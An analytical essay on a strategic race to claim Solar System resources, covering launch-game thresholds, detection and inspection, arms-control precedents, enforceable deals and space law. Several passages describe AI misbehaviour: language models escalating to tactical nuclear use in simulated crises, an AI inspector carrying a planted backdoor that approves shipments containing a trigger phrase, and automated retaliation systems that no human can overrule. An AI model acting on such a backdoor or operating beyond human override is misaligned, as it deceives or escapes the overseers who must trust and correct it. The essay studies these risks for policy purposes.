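In 1967 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, admitted that the American nuclear lead was larger than the country needed. He said that planners in 1961 did not know how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, so they prepared for the most it could build. The Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for its weakness, and later built a huge force of its own. The United States had built up its forces to guard against a Soviet lead that did not exist, and this helped turn the Soviet Union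 into a serious competitor.

Such a mistake would be worse in space, where an industry could grow about 80-fold in the nearly four years it took to correct the estimate after Sputnik. It would also be harder to undo. The superpowers were later able to scrap many of their missiles under treaties because missiles do not build more missiles, but a power that learned in the fourth year that its rival had never launched would have to dismantle an industry it had come to depend on.

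### The AI race of 2026

Some people building advanced AI say they are in a race they would like to slow down. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed a law that would let the government block risky training. The law would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

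The companies have kept competing. Anthropic released a model on 9 November that set a record on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. By 17 November, Epoch AI had found that OpenAI's newest model roughly matched it.

The leaders' words and actions so far fit three explanations. They may be security seekers who want everyone to slow down but fear slowing down alone. Their companies may be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which they would also gain from a rule that bound all of them. Or they may simply want to hold back their competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture".

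Governments could test companies by offering a binding rule and seeing which ones accepted it. The rule would have to cover foreign rivals, since a company that trusted its American competitors might still fear a Chinese one. Post-AGI powers would face the same problem, but with no government above them to offer such a rule.

A delay in releasing an AI model is also easier to recover from than a delay in building industry in space. AI companies have often caught up with one another within months, so being late once has not put them permanently behind. But if industry in space doubled every month, a power that started 90 days after its rival would begin with about an eighth of the rival's industry.

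### Language models in simulated crises

If powers hand more of these decisions to AI, the models' habits may matter more than those of students and statesmen. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model ever surrendered or gave in completely.

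GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply as a known deadline approached. A power that believed it was about to lose its last chance to claim a share of the Solar System would be giving its AI advisers the same kind of deadline.

Models from different companies also behave differently. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros entered several in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Google's models exploited partners who cooperated too readily and punished those who defected. OpenAI's models went on cooperating even when they lost many points by doing so.

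Stronger models have since replaced all of these, and the simulated leaders knew that no one would die. Payne's crises also began with two powers already in confrontation, while the launch game begins before either power has acted. These simulations don't measure how often a model would start a race from a calm beginning. They do suggest that a power should ask which model advises its rival, and whether that model's advice assumes that time is short.

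## Whether a rival's restraint can be verified

A power that doubts its rival's promises can watch what the rival builds. Claiming space resources takes rockets, factories, solar collectors or machines that launch probes toward other stars, all of which other powers could in principle see. Whether watching makes it safe for a power to hold off on its own claims depends on how early it reveals a rival's launch, and on what else it reveals.

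### What there is to see

The times in the last column are rough.

| What a rival might do | What gives it away | Who can see it today | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send cargo up from Earth | The heat of the rocket's exhaust | Countries with missile-warning satellites, including the United States, Russia and China | Minutes, though the cargo's purpose may stay unclear for years |
| Build industry on the Moon | Landings, radio traffic and new structures | Countries with spacecraft orbiting the Moon | Days or weeks, if somebody is looking |
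| Build industry on asteroids | Reflected sunlight, waste heat and radio traffic | Nobody watches for this, though asteroid surveys might notice | Months or years |
| Put collectors near the Sun | Reflected sunlight and waste heat | Nobody watches for this either | Perhaps only once the swarm is large |
| Send small probes to other stars | The launcher and its power supply | Nobody has built such a launcher yet | Long before the first probe leaves, if anyone sees the launcher going up |

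Counting a rival's rocket launches reveals little about what the rockets carry. If a first mover needed 100 tons of equipment to set up its industry, the equipment would amount to less than 5 percent of the mass SpaceX launched in 2025.

Tracking is patchy even in busy orbits. *Protecting cislunar space* (Bender, 2025) reports that when the satellite Intelsat 33e broke up in October 2024, a commercial network that listens for radio signals noticed before traditional tracking systems did. Near the Moon, the problem "is different math and needs different tools", according to the head of the US Space Force, quoted in Breaking Defense's *With eyes on future NASA moon base* (2026).

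The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) has been preparing two experimental satellites for this region. According to AFRL, Oracle-M is meant to track objects whose positions are known, while Oracle-P would search for unknown or lost ones. AFRL says Oracle-P could launch in 2027. Aviation Week's *Space Force Readying Launch AFRL Cislunar SSA Satellite* reported that Oracle-M could fly by the end of 2026, but that the Space Force was reviewing its launch schedule.

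DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, plans a more ambitious sensor about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, towards the Sun. The Debrief reports that the sensor should be able to track objects one metre wide from 2 million kilometres away and check on each at least every 12 hours.

Asteroids are much harder to watch. A structure in the middle of the asteroid belt would have to be about 340 metres wide to look as bright from near Earth as DARPA's one-metre object. Even at its closest, it would be about 127 times farther away, and sunlight there is only a seventh as strong. A new industry's first collectors could easily be that large, but each would look like another faint asteroid among the more than a million already known.

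Collectors near the Sun could be concealed from Earth by turning them edge-on or keeping them on the far side of the Sun. Three telescopes spread around Earth's orbit would prevent both. A flat collector that was edge-on to all three would have to lie in the plane of Earth's orbit. That plane also contains the Sun, so the collector would be edge-on to the Sun too and produce no power.

A small probe would be almost impossible to catch once it had left. A one-kilogram probe travelling at 99 percent of the speed of light would pass the orbit of Neptune in a little over four hours. But accelerating it would take at least as much energy as the world now uses in about eight hours, so a power worried about probes should look for the launcher.

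### How detection changes the game

Let q be the probability that a watching power catches a launch in time, meaning early enough to launch too and get the payoff for a mutual launch, P. A power that launches against a waiting rival then gets P instead of T with probability q. A power that waits while its rival launches gets P instead of S with the same probability. The two gaps in the launch game become

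g = W − T + q(T − P)

L = (1 − q)(P − S).

In the original example, W is 10, T is 8, P is 4 and S is 1. If q is 0.5, g rises from 2 to 4 and L falls from 3 to 1.5, so the launch threshold rises from 0.40 to 4/5.5, or 0.73. The table also shows the case where launching alone is worth 12, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma when nobody can detect a launch.

| Chance of catching a launch in time | Threshold if launching alone is worth 8 | Threshold if launching alone is worth 12 |
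|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | None: launching always pays |
| 25% | 0.57 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 75% | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a power that launches undetected gains 2 compared with both powers waiting, but it loses 6 if its rival detects the launch. Once the chance of detection exceeds 25 percent, a power that expects its rival to wait does better to wait as well.

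A modest chance of detection could also stop suspicion from spreading. In the earlier example where 14 percent of powers were expansionists, fear eventually led every power to launch. Suppose those powers differ only in how much they would gain by launching alone. The greediest power values launching alone at 11, so it gains 1 by launching undetected and loses 6 if a rival catches it. If the chance of detection is above one in seven, even this power would rather wait, as long as it expects the others to wait. No power would then launch unprovoked, so the fear that led the others to launch would not take hold.

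Watching helps even if only one side can do it. If one power catches half of its rival's launches while its own stay hidden, both thresholds rise to 0.57, because the watching power loses less by waiting and the watched power expects to gain less by launching.

### Information without warning

Detection that comes too late does little to raise q. In *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), a Canadian AI researcher makes this point about a possible agreement on AI training. If monitors discovered a forbidden training run only after the developer had finished and copied the model, they would have "information, not a warning".

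A government may respond late to a rival's industry in space because it detects the growth late or because it then takes time to act. Suppose telescopes detect a swarm only once it is 1,000 times its original size, and the government then takes three months to respond. The swarm's lead at detection is 1,000-fold, however fast it grew. Over the next three months, that lead is multiplied by 1.3 if industry doubles every 0.63 years, but by 8 if it doubles every month. Better telescopes would reduce the lead at detection, while the growth after detection depends on how quickly the government can act.

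A power still gets a third of the total if it starts one doubling time late, which is seven and a half months at the slower rate but only one month at the faster one.

The journey to an asteroid can provide much of the warning that a rival has abandoned restraint. NASA's OSIRIS-REx took a little over two years to reach the asteroid Bennu. Suppose a rival's factory needs a year to reach its asteroid and can't copy itself on the way. A power that recognised the factory as it left Earth and sent its own a month later would start one month behind. If it noticed only when the factory began work, it would start at least a year behind, far too late if industry doubled every month.

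Watching departures from Earth is far more useful than watching asteroids, at least at first. It is no longer enough once a power has factories in space that can build more factories without new equipment from Earth.

Weapons that are slow to build have been much easier to limit. Between the world wars, the great powers capped their largest warships without any inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could reveal a violation while rivals still had time to respond. Coe and Vaynman (2019) conclude from such cases, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, that the faster a state can arm, and the more its new weapons would matter, the more closely others have to watch it. An industry that doubled every month would be an extreme case on both counts.

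### When inspection reveals too much

If a rival's telescopes are too poor to verify a power's restraint, the power could let the rival inspect its factories and cargo. Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely do this, given how much they could save by not arming. In their model, one state might arm in secret and another wants to be sure it isn't. Inspections make cheating easier to catch, but they also reveal information that would help the inspecting state in a war. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep its word. If deterring cheating takes more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even if both states would be better off with one.

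Coe and Vaynman find that without that problem, two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could open up until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

Inspection could easily undo its own benefits in the launch game. If inspectors raised the chance of catching a launch from 50 to 75 percent, that alone would lift the threshold from 0.73 to 0.87. But if they also learned enough about each side's launch sites to let an attacker cripple those sites, the payoff from waiting while the rival launched might fall from 1 to −3. The threshold would then be 0.74, almost its original level.

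Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed them to protect his own life. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and this contributed to the 2003 invasion.

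Weak powers have a further reason to refuse inspections. In the 1930s, Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have shown how little it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had found out, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

A power with few rockets could also worry that inspections would expose its weakness. Suppose each side believes the other has a 50 percent chance of detecting a launch and responding, so both have a threshold for launching of 0.73. If inspectors discover that the weaker power couldn't respond at all, the stronger one's threshold falls to 0.57. If the stronger power also assigns a payoff of 12 to launching alone, it would then launch even if it were certain that the weaker one would wait. Secrecy may therefore protect the weaker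 power by letting it bluff, though its rival could mistake the secrecy for preparation. The weaker power also has Sandberg's reason to hide, which is that full visibility favours the richer side in a race to the stars.

A leading power may be reluctant to warn its rival. Daley points out that if it expects a small lead to become permanent, giving a warning sacrifices part of that advantage, while the power behind would welcome the warning. Daley thinks mutual warning is most plausible when neither side can be sure a lead would last.

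States have sometimes avoided the trade-off. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles that were small and mobile enough to escape satellites. In the early 1980s, the United States had proposed inspections anywhere at any time, until its own officials realised they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. Negotiators later settled on narrower checks. At a Soviet factory in Votkinsk, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same job in Utah (Uppsala University, 2026).

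A sensor at a spaceport could do something similar, but it would need something definite to detect. A banned missile has a known size and shape, whereas a self-copying factory is a collection of furnaces, robots and machine tools, each with ordinary uses, and its owner could launch them on separate rockets.

### Why superintelligence may be easier to monitor

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) consider how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely a country's economy and armed forces rely on it. Inspectors have to look more closely when those uses are hard to tell apart, and they will come across more secrets when the technology is widely used. Missile silos are easy to recognise and have no civilian use, whereas a fermenter, in an example Daley gives, may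 produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, possibly in a building full of trade secrets.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman apply these ideas to a race for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at almost everything. They call the race a trust dilemma because it could lead to war, loss of control over the AI, or the end of democracy in the winning country. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone is worth 2, a mutual race 1, and holding back alone 0. This means g is 8 and L is 1, so a state should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89 percent likely to race. They conclude that states could cooperate even if verification were far from perfect.

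Katzke and Futerman expect monitoring to be fairly good. They argue that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites could see, and that no economy would yet depend on superintelligence. States could also separate the data centres that train such AI from those that run military AI, so that inspectors would see fewer secrets. Katzke and Futerman concede that monitoring would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use much less computing power. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* is more pessimistic, arguing that the United States and China could easily miss important signs of a rival's progress, or mistake normal activity for a threat and sabotage it needlessly.

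Space industry does worse than a superintelligence project on both of Vaynman and Volpe's tests, because many of its machines have two uses and economies could soon rely on them. In its analysis of orbital data centres, Forethought estimates that solar power in space would be cheaper than the best off-grid solar power on the ground if launch costs fell below about $250 per kilogram. A rival would then have to distinguish the start of a claim on the Sun from a growing number of profitable solar arrays.

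A launcher for interstellar probes would be much easier to monitor than growth within the Solar System, because it would be large, conspicuous and of little use to the rest of the economy. Powers might therefore find it easiest to verify that a rival is not sending probes to other stars, although growth within the Solar System could decide which power dominates first.

The payoffs in space also leave less room for error. The threshold in the original launch game was 40 percent, compared with 89 percent in Katzke and Futerman's example.

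### Inspectors that give one answer

Human inspectors could start work today, but they can't watch everything all the time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reaches this conclusion about data centres, and it would be far harder to station inspectors at factories scattered across the Solar System. Inspectors also remember what they see, so every visit risks revealing more than the host agreed to show.

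Several recent proposals would give the job to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest AI inspectors that examine confidential material and report only whether the other side is complying. For space, this could work in five steps:

1. The two powers agree on a narrow question, such as whether a shipment contains equipment that could build a copy of itself.
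2. They choose an AI system, and both examine it.
3. They install it on computers that both have checked, with no outside connection.
4. The inspected power gives it designs, cargo records and sensor readings.
5. The system answers yes or no, and the powers erase its memory.

Cryptography offers another way to keep the data private. According to Lawfare, one side can run an agreed program on its secret data and prove to the other that the result is genuine, without revealing the data. This suits precise questions, such as whether a total is below a limit. An AI inspector could judge less precise questions, such as whether a group of machines amounts to a self-copying factory.

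None of these verification tools is ready to use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimated that a mutually trusted AI inspector would take one to four years to develop. It also raised the problem that a model capable enough for the job might not be trustworthy enough. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests running private computations for verification in a data centre that both sides have checked. According to that paper, such a scheme could be possible within a few years, given serious effort.

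Older verification methods that rely on people may weaken as AI takes over more work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, and three of them rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and spying. Scher and Thiergart suggest building AI systems that refuse to break international agreements, which would build some of the restraint into a space programme. They think this is probably feasible for the AI of 2024 after a few years of research, but perhaps extremely difficult for much more capable systems.

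### Checking the inspector

An AI inspector can fail even if both powers have read every line of its code. The inspected power could feed it false records, so somebody still has to check those records against the cargo. Either power could also have planted a hidden behaviour during training, such as approving any shipment whose paperwork contains a certain phrase. Reading the code wouldn't reveal this, because the behaviour would be stored in the billions of numbers the model learned.

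Even short answers can reveal secrets. Thirty yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one item among a billion, so a rival free to choose the questions could use them to find a hidden base. Daley wants designers to test how much a system that gives such answers reveals under repeated questioning, and to let the inspected side check what the system recorded and kept. Stored answers could also reveal more in future, when better AI can combine them with satellite pictures and trade data.

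An inspector that may be corrupt can still be useful. Suppose a power thinks there is an even chance that its rival is secretly launching. An honest inspector would catch 90 percent of secret launches and never accuse an innocent power, so a clean report would cut the estimate from 50 percent to 9 percent. If there were also an even chance that the inspector was corrupt and approved everything, a clean report would cut the estimate only to 35 percent. That is below the original 40 percent threshold, so the power could wait.

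This works only if a rival that is planning to launch and one that isn't are equally likely to have corrupted the inspector. But a power planning to launch has much more reason to try. If every such power succeeded and no other power tried, a clean report would leave the estimated chance that the rival is planning to launch at 50 percent.

Rivals have usually preferred to inspect each other themselves. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 31 arms control agreements and found that in 58 of 61 arrangements between two parties, each side's own people did the checking. Neutral inspectors could in theory keep everything secret except the verdict, but Coe and Vaynman note that states may doubt their impartiality or fear that a rival has infiltrated them. The United States reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspections in Iraq.

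Two powers could follow the usual practice of each supplying its own inspector, but make the inspector an AI that runs on sealed computers inside the other's territory. The sending power would have less reason to fear that the inspector would lie to it, and the host could stop the inspector from sending out anything beyond the agreed answer. The host would still have to trust that the answer contained no hidden message, and the sender would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the computers.

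How much doubt a state accepts about a rival's compliance is partly a political choice. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that neither number came from seismology, which could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Opponents of an agreement on space could likewise describe a way to hide a factory and insist on ever more intrusive inspections, which would make the inspected power more worried about spying.

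Daley recommends that rivals test monitoring methods together before their negotiating positions become fixed. Scientists from many countries did this for the monitoring of nuclear tests, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted some of their ideas, but their work took two decades. Powers whose industries might double in size within months would need to begin well before any of them could launch.

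## Agreements and postures that make waiting safer

Good monitoring lets a power check that its rival has kept a promise, but both sides also need terms that they would rather keep than break. Suppose two equal powers are negotiating over the Solar System, and whichever launches first can expect a share f of it at a cost c. Neither will stick to a deal that gives it less than f − c, so a division can last only if

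2(f − c) ≤ 1.

If f is 0.7 and c is 0.1, each power demands 0.6. The demands add up to 1.2, so no split can satisfy both. If f is 0.55 and c is still 0.1, each demands 0.45, and any split that gives each side between 45 and 55 percent will hold.

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the general rule for two states in a dispute. Let p₁ be one state's chance of winning if it strikes first and p₂ its chance if it strikes second. No peaceful division is self-enforcing if p₁ − p₂ is larger than the two sides' combined costs of fighting. In the first example the gap is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the combined costs are only 0.2. Both sides would still prefer many possible deals to a fight, since they can't both go first, but neither can trust the other to keep one. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to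 shoot the other in the back. Repeated interaction doesn't help them, because the one who is killed can't retaliate.

The first mover's share, f, depends largely on how fast industry grows. If launching costs a tenth of the total, there is a split both powers would accept as long as the first mover gets no more than 60 percent. A power whose industry doubles every 0.63 years needs a head start of about four and a half months to reach that share. If its industry doubles every month, it needs only about 18 days. An agreement between powers growing that fast would therefore fail unless each could answer a launch within about 18 days or they added a penalty for going first.

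Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out every deal. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first, he finds none who thought that one side would want to attack no matter how their disputes were settled. He thinks first-strike advantages more often leave a narrow range of workable deals, which a small misjudgement can destroy. He also calls it "farfetched" that two states would fail to reach joint restraint if their only problem were a stag hunt, since they could talk. The laboratory results and Baliga and Sjöström's model suggest he is too confident that talking would work.

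### Deals that shift the balance

Negotiation can itself change who is stronger. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, observes that a state that makes an offer instead of attacking gives its rival the next chance to strike first. He shows that this has the same effect as a sudden shift in power. If a conflict would destroy a fraction d of what is at stake, patient states can't keep the peace when the shift is larger than

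d / (1 − d).

With d at 10 percent, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough. Powell's result also applies to a state that expects its rival to outgrow it. According to Fearon, such a state attacks mainly because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack. A power that expected its rival to have much better robots next year could launch now for the same reason, even if it knew its rival's intentions perfectly.

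The same limit applies to concessions. Two powers can safely divide the asteroids one at a time if each asteroid changes the balance only slightly. Conceding the orbits closest to the Sun, from which one swarm could shade another, might shift the balance too far in a single step. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands that he seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad. Fearon writes that the Finns feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the refusal led to a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

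European governments once had a partial remedy called compensation. A state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, so that they had less reason to attack it. To avoid a race, a power that opened a large mine in space could likewise give its rival launch capacity or a mine of equal value.

### Why an early deal is cheaper

In Forethought's essay on early agreements, Fin Moorhouse argues that powers should agree to share resources before they know who would win. In his example, the winner of a race gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1, and both sides would much rather split the resources evenly than race at even odds.

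The table shows how the room for a deal shrinks as one side pulls ahead.

| Leader's chance of winning the race | Least the leader would accept | Least the other side would accept | Units left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

An even split suits both sides as long as neither has more than about a 92 percent chance of winning. Moorhouse shows that the expected surplus from a deal always shrinks with time, because the odds are as likely to become more lopsided as less, and a shift toward lopsided odds reduces the surplus more than an equal shift toward even odds increases it. The weaker side therefore wants to sign early. The stronger side has some reason to hold out, but the weaker side can offer it a larger share to sign now, and both still gain.

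This argument depends heavily on powers caring much more about avoiding ruin than about getting rich. A power that wanted as many units as possible, perhaps because it hoped to fill the galaxy with happy minds, would value the race at 5,000.5 units and turn down an even split of 5,000. The argument also depends on both sides agreeing on the odds. If each thought it had a 95 percent chance of winning, each would demand 6,310 of the 10,000 units.

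The third is that a race is a gamble for everything, which explains most of the difference between Moorhouse's optimism and Fearon's arithmetic. A cautious power will give up a lot to avoid a gamble. But if launching first guarantees 60 percent, even after subtracting the losses from racing, no amount of caution will make a power settle for 50. Fearon similarly argues that weapons technology that makes total victory and total defeat more likely can make peace easier, because states that care most about survival have more to fear from a fight. A race whose loser might lose everything could therefore be easier to prevent than a race for a comfortable majority.

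An early deal also seems to conflict with the reason for waiting, which is to think before making permanent decisions. Moorhouse acknowledges this and suggests that early deals could settle only who owns what, and leave open what the owners may do with it. Powers could also agree in advance to cancel a deal if a future AI system that both trusted judged it badly conceived. That would protect them from some mistakes, but it would also give a side that came to regret the deal a way to dispute it.

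### Making a deal hold

No court can force the United States or China to keep its word, so Moorhouse describes several ways the powers could enforce a deal themselves.

The powers could grow in step and retaliate against small violations. Suppose the payoffs of the launch game came every round, launching alone was worth 12, and one betrayal led to a permanent race. A power would then keep the agreement as long as it valued the next round at least a quarter as much as the current one. That condition is easy to meet, but only if the victim of a betrayal can still retaliate. Moorhouse cites the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences so that each superpower stayed vulnerable to the other. Powers in space might likewise have to leave their factories exposed, but exposed factories are also good targets for a surprise attack, so this could increase the fear it was meant to reduce.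 A rival might also collect the technology it needed to break away, which Moorhouse thinks could be easy to hide.

A treaty with an expiry date commits its members to less. The powers could agree on resources they might use in the next 20 years and promise to negotiate about the rest near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty had a similar provision for review after 30 years, and Moorhouse thinks this may have made the treaty possible. But whoever is stronger when the talks reopen will get better terms, so each power has a reason to race in the last few years.

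A treaty's expiry date does more damage in a prisoner's dilemma, where powers most need a treaty, than in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, both powers launch in the last round whatever happened before, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before that. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, and the treaty fails from the start. In a stag hunt, two powers can go on waiting up to the deadline and beyond it, because each still prefers to wait if the other does.

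Each power could also hand some decisions to AI systems that it couldn't overrule. Such a system might respond automatically to a violation, like the Soviet Union's "Dead Hand", which could order nuclear retaliation after the country's leaders were dead. Moorhouse imagines a less crude version that matches its response to the size of the violation. Each power could instead install a system that would damage its own industry if it broke the deal. If launching alone was worth 12 and waiting together was worth 10, damage worth more than 2 would make launching alone worse than waiting.

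It is hard to convince the rival that the device is real. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it is fake, and expects a power with a fake device to launch. The rival then sees a 50 percent chance of a launch, which is above the 40 percent threshold in the original example, so it launches. An automatic system would also act on false alarms, with nobody able to call it off.

Finally, the powers could build a joint force, run by AI systems bound to the treaty and strong enough to stop either of them. Governments have never managed this, because each would have so much to gain by controlling the force. Moorhouse thinks AI might change that, since both sides could design its motives together and, in principle, make them easy to check and impossible to alter. For the near future, this is the least convincing of his proposals, because it is hard to find a behaviour that somebody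 planted in training.

A joint force would also need to be very large if it acted late. Suppose seizing a base takes four times the resources needed to hold it, and two equal powers hold everything the joint force does not. To overcome one of them without help from the other, the force would need two-thirds of all resources. So the strong defences that make a power feel safe while it waits also make it hard to punish a power that cheats. A force that could act within weeks of a launch could be much smaller, because it would face only a few factories.

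Moorhouse is unsure whether any such deal could work but is more hopeful than not, partly because the powers could combine these methods. He also suspects that leaders might reject the best ones as too strange and untested.

### Being ready to follow

A power that can't get an enforceable deal might prepare everything it needs for a launch and then hold back. If its rival launched, the power could follow within days, so the rival would gain little by going first. The power could then wait without much risk, even if it was quite suspicious of its rival.

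But preparing to follow looks exactly like preparing to lead. Suppose both powers need 90 days to prepare a launch, and ten days to notice the other's preparations and decide how to respond. If one begins, the other launches ten days after it. That gap is shorter than the 18 days that would break a deal between powers whose industries double every month. If one power cuts its preparation time to ten days, however, it could launch just as its rival was deciding to respond. It would then have a 90-day head start and end up with about 89 percent of the Solar System.

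Preparation also has a mixed effect on the launch thresholds. Suppose each power can at first answer half of the other's launches in time, which gives both a threshold of 0.73. One power then prepares until it can answer three-quarters of its rival's launches, and its own launches become fast enough that the rival can answer only a quarter of them. The prepared power's threshold rises to 0.80. The rival's falls slightly, to 0.69, because the rival has less to gain from launching but more to fear from waiting. The rival also has to consider that the prepared power may value launching alone more than it appears to. If that value is 12, the prepared power no longer loses anything by launching unprovoked.

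Mobilising to show resolve may fail to convince rivals, or it may start the war it was meant to deter. In 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, worried that France and Britain would back Russia because they took German mobilisation for a bluff, when for Germany it meant war. Fearon argues that a convincing signal of resolve usually has to carry some risk of war, because a bluffing state would otherwise send it too. A power that wanted to show it would answer a rival's launch with its own would face the same choice between a display too mild to convince anyone and one that might start the race.

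Readiness is safest when both powers are equally prepared and can see each other's preparations. They could store equal sets of factory equipment on the ground, far from any rocket, with the rival's cameras on the doors. If one power began moving its equipment to a launch site, the other would see this and could start moving its own at nearly the same time. Both would have to accept that the slower side may catch up in preparation while the equipment is in storage, and a power with a lead in rockets would dislike that.

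The expense of staying prepared could also lead two powers to give up waiting. Powell shows that a state may choose to fight because deterring its enemy year after year would cost more than trying to get rid of the threat. In the version of the launch game where peace brings a benefit of 1 a year and waiting together is worth 10 in total, spending more than a fifth of that yearly benefit on readiness would push the value of waiting below 8, the value of launching alone.

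### What the law says now

The main law on claims in space is the 1967 *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, usually called the Outer Space Treaty. Article II forbids "national appropriation by claim of sovereignty, by means of use or occupation", or in any other way. Under Article VI, a government is responsible for what its companies do in space and must authorise and supervise it, so a power can't escape the rules by acting through a private firm.

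The treaty would do much less to stop a power that never claimed anything. Article I leaves space free for every state to use, and Article VIII lets a state keep control of whatever it launches. A country that covered an asteroid with factories would own the factories and could truthfully say it had claimed no land. Another country could request consultations under Article IX but could not veto the project.

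Inspection has a similar gap. Article XII opens stations and equipment "on the moon and other celestial bodies" to visitors from other member states that grant the same access, after reasonable notice. Solar collectors orbiting the Sun aren't on a celestial body, so the rule would cover an asteroid mine but not the collectors it supplied.

A state can leave the treaty a year after giving notice. If it obeyed the rules during that year, its rivals would get far more warning than most telescopes could provide. But a state that used the notice as cover for a launch could expand its industry about 4,000-fold before its withdrawal took effect.

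American law is more permissive. A 2015 act, now chapter 513 of the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, entitles citizens to own, use and sell any space resources they extract, subject to the country's international obligations. The act defines a space resource as a non-living resource in place in outer space, including water and minerals. An article in The Space Review argues that this definition is loose enough to include land. The distinction between owning a place and owning what is extracted from it makes sense for a small mine, but means little if the miners plan to take the whole asteroid apart.

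In a 2020 executive order, the United States said it does not see space as a global commons. It also rejected the 1979 Moon Agreement, a stricter treaty that only 18 countries had ratified. The United States and 108 other countries had joined the Outer Space Treaty.

The United States has since built support for its approach through the Artemis Accords, which NASA (2026) describes as practical principles for countries in its Artemis Moon programme. Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). The Accords are not binding, but they treat resource extraction as compatible with the ban on appropriation and provide for temporary "safety zones" around each country's operations. These zones could prevent accidents, but they would also let whoever arrived first keep others at a distance. China and Russia have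 not signed, so the Accords do little to reassure the powers most likely to be rivals.

### Limits that start later or end by themselves

In Forethought's essay *How to Make the Future Better*, William MacAskill expects the default to be "seizers keepers", where whoever grabs a resource first keeps it indefinitely. He suggests several ways to restrict this while governments still think large-scale expansion is too far off to fight over:

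- Countries could ban the use of certain kinds or amounts of space resources, or require approval from several governments first.
- A limit could take effect only when some condition is met, for example when the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's.
- Any new law or treaty on space could say that travel beyond the Solar System needs international agreement, or is allowed only for science.

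The 1 percent trigger would be easy to agree to now, because it doesn't restrict anyone yet. But an industry of that size needs fewer than seven doublings to match Earth's economy, which could take only months, so governments would have to agree on every detail before the trigger was reached. They would also have a reason to expand quickly just before that point. If one power had 0.8 percent and the other 0.2 percent when a freeze began, the freeze would preserve a fourfold lead. A separate limit for each power would remove most of that incentive.

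MacAskill thinks the clause on travel beyond the Solar System could become law without much resistance, since no government plans such a trip. It would also suit a power wary of its rivals, because a probe launcher is easier to detect than a mining operation. The clause would not affect competition within the Solar System.

He also recommends that new institutions for space expire unless governments renew them, because nobody yet knows what good rules would look like. His precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

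A ban on claims in space would be safer if it continued until the powers agreed on something better, even if talks failed. Intelsat's interim terms stayed in place in this way until new ones replaced them. If a ban lapsed after 20 years, every power would have a date to prepare for. Permissions, however, would be safer if they expired unless renewed.

### Letting AI systems compete while people think

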